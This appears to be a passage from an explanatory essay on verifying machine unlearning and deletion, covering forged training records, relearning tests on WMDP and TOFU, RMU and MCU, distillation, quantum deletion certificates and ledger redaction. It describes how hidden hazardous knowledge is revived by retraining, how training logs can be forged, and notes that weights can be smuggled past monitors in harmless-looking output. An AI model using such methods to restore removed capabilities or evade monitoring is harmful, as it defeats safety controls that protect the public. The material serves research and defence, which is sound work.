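where d is the number of values in a record and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the record barely changes the gradient. If d − r = 100, a tolerance ten times as strict makes the bound 10^50 times as small. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which an auditor could in principle detect with statistical tests. But the probability argument assumes that the data is spread out rather than concentrated on a few values. Real datasets contain copies and near-copies, and these can serve as substitutes without looking unusual at all.

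### Collisions in training and in ledgers

In the announcement of a talk on this work, Baluta calls a training step "collision-resistant", cryptographers' term for hashes, if no other data could have produced it. If every step had this property, a verifier could treat the recorded weights much like an ordinary hash of the batches. Without this property, training is more like a chameleon hash, because different contents can fit the same value. Here {1, 5} and {2, 4} both fit the weight 0.3, just as contents 5 and 1 in the ledger example both fitted the hash 18, each with its own random number.

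A redactable ledger's collisions are exact and deliberate, and only someone with the trapdoor can produce them. Collisions in training are a by-product of averaging, and the known ones in realistic models are approximate. Anyone with the training record and suitable data can look for them, so a match doesn't show who changed the record or whether they had permission.

An edit also removes the diagnosis from block 1, whereas a swapped batch leaves the weights with whatever they learned from the patient's page.

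### Random batches and a check for near-duplicates

zkUnlearner, the proof system by Wang and colleagues, has two protections against forging. The first takes the choice of batches away from the provider. It uses a verifiable random function, which turns an input and a secret key into a number that others can't predict but can check with a public key. The provider has to use these numbers to pick the records for each batch.

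If one of 1,024 records is deleted, a provider that chooses freely can form about 3.3 × 10^23 different batches of ten. With the random function, it gets only the 103 batches in one pass through the data. Wang and colleagues don't prove that the remaining chance of an approximate match is negligible, because that chance depends on the model, the data and the tolerance. The provider must also fix its key and inputs in advance, or it could try many until it got the batches it wanted.

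Random selection doesn't help if another record is nearly a copy of the deleted one, because a normal pass through the data will include the near-copy. The second protection therefore requires the provider to prove, before each update and for every record in the batch, whether the record's gradient lies within a set distance of the deleted record's gradient. Wang and colleagues call records within that distance "gradient replicas".

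Suppose the patient's record is 5, another record is 5.01 and the limit is 0.05. In the one-weight model their gradients always differ by 0.01, so the check flags the second record. It doesn't flag 2 or 4, whose gradients differ from the patient's by 3 and 1, even though the batch {2, 4} has the same effect as {1, 5}. Only the random choice of batches guards against combinations like this.

A verifier who orders full retraining can also require new random starting weights. Forging, as Thudi and colleagues define it, reuses the old run's weights, which wouldn't match the new starting weights. The provider would have to find batches that lead from the new starting weights to the old model. Suliman and colleagues report that earlier attempts to do this were unlikely to succeed.

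### Authentic records and other people's data

Wang and colleagues treat near-duplicates as a forging risk, but a flagged record may not be part of a forgery. Thudi and colleagues compare training to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. Two friends lend identical bricks, the builder uses only one of them, and its owner asks for it back. Thudi and colleagues ask whether the builder may return the other friend's brick and leave the castle as it is.

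Suppose a local newspaper also printed the patient's diagnosis, in nearly the same words as the page she wants removed. The model might then still reflect her diagnosis because it was trained on the newspaper article. Verifying that the provider's training record is authentic does not settle whether this has happened.

| | No other source in the data | The newspaper article stays in the data |
|---|---|---|
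| The provider retrained without her page | The record is authentic, and the new model never trained on the diagnosis | The record is authentic, but the model may still reveal the diagnosis |
| The provider kept the old weights and altered the record | The record is false, and the model may still reveal the diagnosis | The record is false, but honest retraining might have given a similar model |

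The answer to the first question depends partly on what the provider published and when. Baluta's thesis describes a dispute in which a company releases a model, someone suspects it was trained on her data, and the company then produces a log that doesn't include her data. A valid log doesn't settle the dispute, because a dishonest company might have constructed it afterwards. If the company released only the final weights, it can still choose both a dataset and a log that support its claim. Naming the dataset at release would limit that choice, and committing to the complete log would limit it further.

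The second question remains even if the log is authentic. The near-duplicate check would probably flag the newspaper article, but Wang and colleagues leave open what should happen next. Removing the article might infringe the newspaper's rights. If every flagged record were removed, a malicious user could force out someone else's data by submitting near-copies of it and then requesting their deletion. Each additional removal would also require more computation.

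The near-duplicate check helps the safety team even less. A paper, a textbook and a forum post may each explain part of the same dangerous method, and their gradients may not be close enough for the check to flag any of them.

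## Does failure to recover knowledge show that it is gone?

A safety team that can't list the documents that teach a dangerous method gets little help from a training record, but it can try to recover the knowledge from the model. In a recovery test, the team trains the unlearned model a little further, usually on text related to the deleted subject, and measures how fast its answers improve. If the knowledge is only hidden, the model should improve faster than one learning the subject for the first time.

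### Why the test needs a control

Suppose a tester has three models and a multiple-choice test on the deleted subject, with four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Before further training | After 100 steps | After 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| Unlearned | 26% | 62% | 69% |
| Control, never trained on the subject | 26% | 31% | 66% |

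The unlearned model and the control start with the same score, so a tester who only asked questions would find no difference between them. After 100 steps of the same training, the unlearned model has regained 36 of the 44 points it had lost, while the control has gained 5. Because the training was the same, the difference comes from their starting weights.

If the control had also reached 62 per cent, the unlearned model's score would show only that the subject is easy to teach. The tester also has to compare the models early enough, because after 2,000 training steps the control has learned most of the subject and the two score almost the same again.

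A proper control has the same design as the unlearned model and the same training data apart from the deleted subject. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could serve as one, but most providers have nothing similar. Without a control, a result like "recovered in 100 steps" is hard to interpret.

### What the WMDP questions measure

Most researchers who test the unlearning of hazardous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), the source of O'Brien and colleagues' biology questions. Publishing questions about real weapons would have spread the answers. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses four-choice questions, written by experts, about knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous material. For example, a cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to infect its target, and a question may cover just one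 of these. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question.

An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) divides the 3,668 into about 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

The makers removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them to check the proxy. Two models scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. A low public score therefore seems to predict a low score on more dangerous questions, at least when the tester asks them directly.

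Researchers still use the benchmark, often with old models. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) tests its method on Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model that has 7 billion weights and is much smaller than the models most people use now.

### How RMU lowers the score

Li and colleagues also introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), the method that Rathi and Radford compared with filtering. RMU works on a model's activations at one layer, written h(t) for the word fragment t. The developer picks a random direction u and a scale c. Further training then pushes the activations for dangerous text towards c·u, which has nothing to do with what the text says, and holds the activations for ordinary Wikipedia text close to their original values h₀(t):

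L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over dangerous text

L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over ordinary text

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The training minimises L, and α sets the weight on preserving the rest of the model. RMU needs only a sample of text on the subject, while a deletion method for personal records needs a list of everything to forget.

On Zephyr-7B, RMU cut the biology score from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2. The score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1. Most of that loss was in subjects close to the targeted ones, as the model did much worse on MMLU's virology and computer security questions.

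These scores can fall while most of the knowledge remains in the model. The training changes weights in only three neighbouring layers. The later layers keep their original weights but receive activations of an unusual size and direction, which they can't process properly. If the model stores a fact in one of the unchanged layers, the fact is still there, and a small change that corrects the activations could make it usable again.

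To look for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to pick the right answer from the activations at each layer. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for prompts that would make a larger model, Yi-34B, answer one biology and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps. It got only gibberish from a model treated with an earlier version of the method, even after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. Li and colleagues concluded from the probes that the method did more than mask the information, but a different kind of test soon gave the opposite result.

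### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the weights after unlearning would have been no different, in any predictable way, had the answer been the other year. In symbols,

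I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method, and I for the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, so they designed a test that approximates it. They split a set of deleted facts at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V. They retrain the unlearned model on T alone and then ask it about V. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing every fact in T would not help anyone guess one in V. For example, knowing the year of one event is almost no help in guessing the year of an unrelated event. If the retrained model answers correctly about V, the retraining can't have taught it those facts, so it must have still had them after unlearning.

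Keeping the retraining facts (T) separate from the test facts makes an expensive control model unnecessary, because a model without the test facts should score near chance however long it trains on T. In a check with invented people and random birth years, a model that had never seen these data reached at most 31.2 per cent on the held-out people, the best of several attempts. The separation also allows much heavier retraining. A tester who retrains a model on the tested facts has to stop before the retraining teaches it the answers.

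Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. In each one, the model retrained on 628 questions and then answered 157 others. The questions came from three sets: years of twentieth-century events, broad groups of MMLU subjects, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger tried RMU, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on text to be kept, and training on wrong answers. They measured

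recovery rate = (score on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (score on V of the original model after the same retraining)

For facts from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88 per cent with every method, provided the unlearning had done little damage elsewhere. The rate is somewhat inflated because it doesn't subtract guessing. If the original model scored 65 per cent, a rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 57, which keeps 32 of the 40 points above guessing, or still four fifths of the knowledge.

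They ran the same test on the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, and most of the lost accuracy returned. Retraining recovered the event dates even after they had applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25 per cent.

A recovery test that finds nothing is more convincing if the tester has shown that it can find hidden knowledge. To check that their test could do this, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 per cent right. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so whatever the first half had stored was still there. The score on those birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining quickly raised it to 83 per cent.

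For the invented birthdays, which the model had learned in a separate round of fine-tuning, recovery rates were below 35 per cent for two of the three methods, though still high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse, but they tried only one dataset of this kind. The result is a reason for caution about benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then delete them, because a method that succeeds there may do worse on a patient's page from the original training data.

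The test also can't cover everything a safety team cares about, because some abilities are hard to split into independent facts. Deeb and Roger give the example of writing code, and planning an experiment is probably similar.

### Unrelated text that revives deleted facts

The retraining text need not be about the deleted subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the conclusion from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, that text on a related topic revives the most. In BLUR, the larger training sets also got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and compared the best scores reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, retraining on meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler revived the old answers about as well as retraining on passages about Harry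 Potter. They measured revival by how many words the new answers shared with the old ones, so some of it may have been in the phrasing rather than the facts.

Their main experiment avoids that weakness because it counts only exact names. It uses TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights that had learned all of them, made it unlearn ten authors, and asked for those authors' full names. They then compared two kinds of further training:

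- other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born
- questions that ask for a full name in the same form as the test, but about authors whom the model was supposed to remember

The second kind, questions about other people, revived far more. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, a few updates on these questions brought back the authors' names, while the questions about the same authors brought back none, even though those questions contain the names.

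Yoon and colleagues explain this by looking at which words the unlearning had made less likely. Nearly all the deleted answers began with "The full name of the author is" or something close to it. Unlearning suppressed this opening more than the names that followed. Once further training on similar sentences restored the opening, the model completed it with the right name.

They also found that paraphrasing the questions in many ways before unlearning them partly fixes the problem. No single opening then dominates, so the training has to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning with paraphrases, none of the names returned in their gradient ascent test. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, because unlearning took fewer steps.

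Hospital records have this kind of fixed form. If a provider unlearns one patient's record and a customer then fine-tunes the model on other patients' records in the same layout, the model might output the first patient's diagnosis again without anyone trying to recover it. The provider can refuse fine-tuning data that mention that patient, but it can't realistically refuse every document with the same headings. A recovery test should therefore include text in the same form as the deleted record, as well as text on the same subject.

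### Methods designed to resist recovery

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, look for the cause in the geometry of the activations. Activations vary a great deal along a few dominant directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along the many others. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and that retraining often reverses over 90 per cent of those changes. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that retraining undoes along direction k after n steps is roughly

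1 − exp(−a · σ_k² · n)

where σ_k² is the variance along that direction and a is a constant. Suppose a·σ_k²·n is 3 for a dominant direction, so that retraining has undone 95 per cent of the change. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining has undone only 3 per cent.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before it calculates the unlearning loss, so that unlearning changes the remaining directions more. MCU can be added to existing methods, and the best results came from combining it with MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain parts of the network away from their original values, and CIR, a 2025 technique, removes dominant directions from the weight updates. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with the split between T and V that Deeb and Roger introduced.

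| Method | Cybersecurity, after unlearning | Cybersecurity, after retraining | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining | MMLU, after biology unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
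| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The last row is a large improvement on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested, and the model loses almost no general knowledge. MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. Adding it to RMU made little difference on these two subjects, and most of the gain in the final combination came from CIR. The result also depends on how many directions the developer removes. Removing two instead of eight raised the biology score after retraining from 26.4 to 36.7 per cent.

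On a short test, a score of 26.4 per cent fits complete removal, but also a small amount of remaining knowledge. With 157 questions, the number that Deeb and Roger used, a model that guesses every answer can easily score up to 7 points above or below the expected 25 per cent by luck. Xiao and colleagues warn against treating such results as a complete safety guarantee, and they leave prompt-based attacks for future work.

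Another reason to distrust a low score is that the method may have damaged the model, as RMU's row shows. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) proposes a measure that multiplies the share of dangerous questions the model can't answer by the share of general questions it can, after correcting both scores for guessing. In the paper's tests, RMU left this measure unchanged or almost unchanged for three of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For the biology figures in the table, the measure is about 0.26 before RMU and 0.27 after it, so the loss of general knowledge offset nearly all of the forgetting.

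Strong results on output tests don't imply resistance to retraining. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) trains a model only until it is very uncertain about each word of a deleted text, and repairs damage to other knowledge along the way. On the smallest TOFU deletion, a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights gave the deleted answers an average probability of 0.2 per cent. Prompts designed to get around the unlearning worked 2.5 per cent of the time. But after one pass of retraining on the deleted facts, BLADE's combined score for forgetting and usefulness fell by an average of 69 per cent across two model sizes, compared with 61 per cent for its closest rival, PDU.

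This retraining used the same facts that the test covered, and the comparison doesn't include a model that never knew them, so some of the fall may come from new learning. With BLADE, however, no recovery test is needed to show that the knowledge remains, because the method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues mention as a practical benefit that switching these off restores the original model. A provider that keeps the two sets separate therefore still stores every deleted fact.

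### Distilling the unlearned model into a new one

A provider can also use distillation, in which a new model (the student) starts from fresh weights and learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). If the teacher has unlearned a subject, its weights may still contain the knowledge, but the student never receives those weights. Knowledge that the teacher's outputs don't express should therefore have little chance of reaching the student.

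*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tests this idea with language and arithmetic tasks. Teacher models that had unlearned part of what they knew by one of three methods, including RMU, were distilled into students that started from random weights. The experiment compared how fast the teachers, the students, and models trained from the start on filtered data relearned the missing material. Distillation made the unlearning more robust. This is stronger evidence than most recovery tests provide because the models trained on filtered data are a proper control.

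The disadvantage is the compute required, since each student trained for as many steps as the original model had, on the same dataset. If a provider can list the documents it wants to delete, it might as well retrain without them. Distillation is more attractive for hazardous knowledge, where no such list exists, but its success then depends on how well the teacher's outputs hide that knowledge. If the teacher still reveals some of it in answers that nobody checked, the student can learn it.

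### What slow recovery is worth

If a model recovers the knowledge faster than a suitable control, that is strong evidence that something remained in the weights. Slow recovery is weaker evidence of removal, because the tester may have chosen the wrong text, the wrong settings or too little training.

Suppose a regulator thinks a method is equally likely to have removed the knowledge or merely hidden it. Suppose the test exposes hidden knowledge four times out of five and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the knowledge is still there falls from 50 to about 17 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real detection rate for a new method is unknown. Deeb and Roger used hidden birthdays to show that their test can detect one kind of hiding. They expect it might miss facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the model.

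A method can also be slow to reverse under the conditions its developers tried, but not under others. RepNoise, an earlier method, is meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. When Deeb and Roger tried a wide range of training settings on a model treated with RepNoise, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. This problem may grow as Deeb and Roger's test becomes standard, because developers can adjust their methods until they pass it.

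A failed recovery attempt is therefore best read as an estimate of how much training it would take to recover the knowledge. It shows that one kind of training, on one kind of text, did not bring the knowledge back within a certain amount of training. The estimate is more useful if the tester also reports how much training a control model needs to learn the subject, and the range of settings tried. Even then, it applies to small models, because almost all the experiments here used models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Larger models might behave differently.

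### When a high cost is enough

For hazardous knowledge, the safety team may only need to estimate how much text, skill and computing an attacker would need to restore it. A natural threshold is the amount needed to teach the same knowledge to the control, a model that never had it. If restoring the knowledge takes as much, whatever remains in the weights gives the attacker no advantage. Partial recovery is also less alarming for hazardous knowledge, because building a weapon takes many correct steps and a model that gets only a few of them right is of limited help.

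That threshold can still be too low. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, restored viral knowledge to filtered protein models for less than $100. If the weights are public, the threshold also has to remain high enough for years, while computing gets cheaper and attackers learn from one another. A provider that keeps the weights private can limit who fine-tunes the model and on what, although the results with lorem ipsum suggest that harmless-looking text might get past such limits.

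An estimate of the effort needed to recover knowledge is much less suitable for a single private record, partly because recovery tests report averages. A score of 31.6 per cent after retraining could come from a model that has forgotten a little of everything, or from one that has kept about 9 per cent of the facts perfectly and guesses the rest. If the patient's diagnosis is among that 9 per cent, it can still be recovered despite the low average. A low average also would not satisfy the EDPB's test for anonymity, which applies to every person in the training data.

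A single recovery run can also expose many people, so the cost per person may be low. If a $1,000 run recovers 10,000 people's records, each record costs ten cents. A customer's routine fine-tuning could also bring back a person's diagnosis by accident, and making attacks expensive would not prevent that.

Testing for her record alone is harder still. As with membership inference, the proper control would be a model retrained without her page. Without that model, the verifier could retrain the unlearned model on other patients' deleted records and then ask it about hers. But this gives only one answer, which may be right by luck, and it requires training on records that other people have asked to have erased.

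## Copies and inferences that a deletion proof does not cover

A provider might retrain its model without the patient's page, publish a valid proof that it did so and pass every recovery test, yet still have the old weights stored on a drive. The proof and the tests cover only the new model. For ordinary data, there is no general way to show that no copy survives elsewhere.

### Why no message can rule out an earlier copy

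Suppose two providers hold the same file. One deletes it. The other copies it to a portable drive, unplugs the drive and then deletes the original. The providers' computers now have the same contents, so they will respond identically to any query from a verifier. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the providers differ only in the unplugged drive, which the verifier can't query.

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use the example of a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe without ever having had the key gives up its contents for good. Returning or deleting an encrypted file does not prove this, because a copy can still be decrypted once the key turns up. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, call proof of deletion impossible in general because a malicious company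 can always make secret copies. They mention exceptions where the company's storage is limited or where quantum data is used.

### Erasing a device of known size

A proof of secure erasure relies on a device's limited storage. The verifier makes the device fill its memory with random data, which leaves no room for anything else. The method is meant to clean cheap devices, such as sensors, that may contain malware. Perito and Tsudik introduced the first such protocol in 2010, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025). Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) present later versions in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*.

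1. The verifier sends as much random data as the device can hold.
2. The device stores the data, overwriting what was there.
3. The verifier asks for a randomly chosen block, times the reply and checks it, then repeats this many times.

If the device secretly keeps old contents in a fraction f of its memory, it lacks the random data that belongs there. Ignoring lucky guesses, its chance of passing r challenges is about

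(1 − f)^r

For f = 0.1 and r = 71, this is about six in 10,000. Gil-Pons and colleagues also use 71 rounds. With that many, the formal analysis guarantees that the device has erased 90 per cent of its memory, with at most a one in 1,000 chance of error. Guaranteeing that it has erased 99 per cent would take hundreds of rounds.

The device could also cheat by having another computer store the random data and answer for it. Earlier protocols therefore required the verifier to isolate the device, for instance in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues use the time limit instead, because a distant computer can't reply fast enough.

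Gil-Pons and colleagues tested seven protocols on three small microcontrollers, erasing only 2 to 8 kilobytes at a time. Erasing more risked overwriting memory that the running program needed. With the fastest hash function for each device, the erasure took about 1 to 31 seconds.

A successful run shows that one device of known size was almost full of random data at the time. It doesn't show whether the device had already sent a copy elsewhere. A copy of malware elsewhere does no harm to the sensor it was removed from, but the patient would care a great deal about a remaining copy of their data. In a data centre, the verifier would also need to know about every drive, and might not be able to tell from response times whether the device under test or a machine in the next rack had replied.

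Watching the data centre's connections from the start would help, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a monitor can't assume the data entering or leaving a computing cluster is what it appears to be. Someone could encode the real weights in harmless-looking output.

### Quantum deletion certificates

Quantum states cannot, in general, be copied. Broadbent and Islam use this to build an encryption scheme in which the recipient can prove deletion. Suppose the patient deposits her record with a hospital, encrypted this way. She encodes random bits in separate particles, choosing one of two encodings, called bases, for each. Measuring a particle in the basis she used gives the right bit, while measuring it in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the original bit.

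The patient scrambles her record using the bits in the first basis and keeps the bits in the second basis for checking. The hospital doesn't know which particles are which. To delete the record, it measures all the particles in the second basis and sends her the results. This destroys the bits needed to unscramble the record. If the hospital instead measured them all in the first basis to preserve the record, it would get each checking bit right only half the time, so with 100 checking bits its chance of passing would be about one in 10^30. The security proof also covers subtler strategies, and the scheme tolerates some noise in the equipment.

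The hospital must not receive the key until it has sent the certificate. If it had both the key and the particles, it could read the record without disturbing the particles and still produce a valid certificate. The scheme therefore suits an encrypted record that nobody has read, but not one that doctors have read or a page that a provider has trained a model on.

Training on the data while it stays encrypted might avoid this problem, but Broadbent and Islam leave that to future work. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends certified deletion to public-key encryption, including a version in which the parties exchange only ordinary messages. But *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) points out that extending the same construction to computing on encrypted data would need a type of encryption that is not known to exist. Today's model weights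 are also ordinary numbers, which a provider routinely copies to many chips to run the model. Putting the weights into quantum form later would not delete the existing copies.

### What deletion means for an honest company

Garg and colleagues set aside dishonest companies and ask how an honest one can know that it has deleted someone's data properly. Their definition, deletion-compliance, compares two worlds. In the real world, the patient gives a company her data and later asks for its deletion. In the ideal world, she never contacts the company, and everyone else behaves as before. The company complies if nobody can tell the worlds apart by examining its memory and everything that outsiders have seen. For any test D that outputs 0 or 1,

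|P(D = 1 in the real world) − P(D = 1 in the ideal world)| ≤ ε

where ε has to be negligibly small. If both worlds are equally likely beforehand, someone who guesses which one they are in can be right with a probability of at most 1/2 + ε/2. The comparison resembles the definition of exact unlearning, but it covers the company's whole memory and its communications as well as the weights of a model.

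This makes the definition demanding. If a company stores files side by side, the gap left by a deleted file can reveal the file's size or owner. To meet the definition, the company must also remove anything it derived from the data, though Garg and colleagues read the GDPR as less strict on this point. It also can't have shown the data to anyone else, because it can't make them forget it.

Some evidence of deletion would violate the definition. The protocol by Eisenhofer and colleagues keeps a hash of every deleted record, and voted redaction leaves the old hash in the block. Garg and colleagues mention a possible relaxation that would let a company remember that it deleted something, but not what it deleted. Even the relaxed definition wouldn't let the company keep a hash from which someone could guess the patient's diagnosis.

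The definition assumes that the company follows its own procedures and keeps track of where it puts each person's data. It doesn't fault the company for links that the company can't know about. For example, a user might register under her real name, receive a pseudonym computed from it, and open a second account under that pseudonym. If she asks the company to delete only the first account, the company isn't at fault even though the second still contains a value derived from her real name.

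Companies often pass data on, and for them the guarantee is conditional. If everyone who received the data also deletes it properly on request, no trace should remain anywhere in the system. If the data turns up later, a recipient is at fault. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but the patient still has to rely on recipients she may never have heard of.

Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that the original definition mixes deletion with privacy, because it requires that no outsider can tell the data was ever there. Their alternative drops this requirement so that more kinds of companies can show they comply. A ledger would fail the original definition even before anyone asked for a deletion, because its participants see the records by design.

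### Old copies of a ledger

After the hospitals agree to blank out the diagnosis in block 1, one of them may ignore the instruction, or blank it out on its main server but forget a backup. Even a redaction approved by vote controls only what nodes show one another. Calandra and colleagues warn that data left in outdated copies puts GDPR compliance in doubt.

Keeping an old copy is easy. Calandra and colleagues report that Bitcoin's whole ledger was 650 gigabytes in July 2025, which fits on one ordinary drive. An entry is also more likely to survive when more operators hold a copy. If each of 10,000 operators independently had a 99.9 per cent chance of deleting the entry, about ten copies would probably survive, and the chance that every copy was deleted would be about one in 22,000. If only five hospitals held copies, each with the same chance of deleting the entry, the chance that every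 copy was deleted would be 99.5 per cent.

*Erasing Data from Blockchain Nodes* (2019) proposes local erasure, in which a node's operator removes data from that node's storage without anyone else's approval. According to *Redactable Blockchain Solutions for IoT* (2024), the operator marks part of a transaction, and the software replaces it with substitute values and saves the redacted version in a separate database. The node uses that version whenever it needs the transaction again. A prototype for Bitcoin keeps the node in sync with the network even if someone later spends money from an erased part of a transaction.

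The erased field normally sets the conditions for spending the money, so a node that has removed it can't fully check them. Calandra and colleagues criticise the method for relying on heuristic assumptions in such cases, and for letting nodes hold inconsistent versions. Local erasure can protect an operator who doesn't want to possess an illegal image, but it helps the patient only if every other operator erases the data too. *Erasing Data from Blockchain Nodes* presents local erasure as a building block for global erasure, not a substitute.

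Whether a deletion is complete can also depend on who reads the data that remains. *GDPR-Compliant Use of Blockchain for Secure Usage Logs* notes that the same log entry can be anonymous to one reader and identifiable to another, depending on what each knows.

### Checkpoints, descendants and downloaded weights

A model can leave more kinds of copies than a ledger, and many of them are not exact copies.

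| Where the diagnosis may survive | Who may have it | Why a verifier may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Backups of the training data or weights | The provider and its storage companies | They are separate from the system in use |
| Checkpoints (weights saved during training) | The provider | One run can produce many, and engineers may move them |
| Fine-tuned versions | The provider and its customers | Their weights differ from the original's |
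| Distilled models | Anyone who trained a model on the original's outputs | They share no weights with the original and may have a different design |
| Downloaded weights | Anyone | Nobody has a complete list of downloads and later copies |

The provider can search its own systems for the first two. If it overlooks a checkpoint saved after training on the patient's page, an engineer might later start a new model from that checkpoint and unintentionally bring the deleted knowledge back into use.

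Fine-tuned versions are harder to trace. A customer who adapted the model before the deletion has a version that may still contain the diagnosis, and other people may have built further models on that version. The provider can withdraw the versions it hosts, but it can only ask other holders to delete theirs, if it knows who they are. Comparing hashes won't find these models, because even rounding the weights to save memory changes the file's hash while leaving the model's behavior much the same.

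A distilled model may have learned the diagnosis. To find out, a verifier would have to test that model, and testing for one person's record is difficult.

Published weights are also easy to keep. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, less than a quarter of the size of Bitcoin's ledger. A holder can keep the model offline indefinitely without updating it, whereas a ledger node has to keep exchanging blocks with other nodes to stay useful.

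The hospitals' redaction has to reach a known list of participants, who all hold the same readable record. An inspector with access to a hospital's systems can search for the diagnosis or check whether an old block is the original. With a published model, the inspector may not know who has a descendant, and may not recognise one. A descendant is in one respect less of a threat to the patient than an old ledger copy, which shows her diagnosis to anyone who opens it. The descendant may have lost the diagnosis during further training, and most users will never ask about her. This doesn't reassure the safety team, because one attacker with one working copy may be enough to cause harm.

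### Deducing a deleted fact

Even if no old copy survives, the model may still have the facts from which someone can work out the deleted one. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented family in which Camila Flores has a child, Wyatt Ross. Suppose a provider makes a model forget this fact, but the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. One of the rules that Wu and colleagues use then gives the fact back:

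(X, husband, Z) and (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

Here X is Camila, Y is Wyatt and Z is Xavier. (The rule ignores stepchildren, which is acceptable in the invented family but not always in real ones.)

The provider therefore has to remove at least one of the two facts as well, and other facts can complicate the choice. Add an invented sister, Nora, and suppose the model knows the following:

1. Camila's husband is Xavier.
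2. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
3. Wyatt's sister is Nora.
4. Camila's child is Nora.
5. Nora's father is Xavier.

Facts 1 and 2 together imply that Wyatt is Camila's child, and so do facts 3 and 4. Removing facts 2 and 4 is not enough, because facts 1 and 5 imply fact 4, which together with fact 3 gives the same answer. Removing facts 2 and 3 works, because nothing about Wyatt remains, but it also deletes the identities of Wyatt's father and sister from the model, which the request did not cover.

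Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned if no chain of rules can derive it from what the model retains. They taught four language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They then tried four methods of deleting 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with a set of 48 rules for deriving facts. Recall measures how much a method removed of a smallest set of facts whose removal would make the relationship deeply unlearned. If that set has four facts and the method removes three, recall is 0.75. Accuracy measures how many of the other facts the model kept.

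No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. When gradient ascent reached a recall of at least 0.8 on Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 0.77, so deleting one fact also removed roughly 160 of the other facts. Removing only the target fact did much less damage.

A model that holds the supporting facts doesn't necessarily infer what follows from them. *Behemoth* (2026) describes training a model on invented facts such as "Mary works at Acme Corp", "Acme is located in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". The model could learn such facts accurately for about 80,000 people, a third fewer than when the facts were unconnected. If it had inferred each third fact from the first two, it would have needed hardly any extra capacity, so it apparently stored many of them separately. But a person can ask the model for the first two facts and infer the third.

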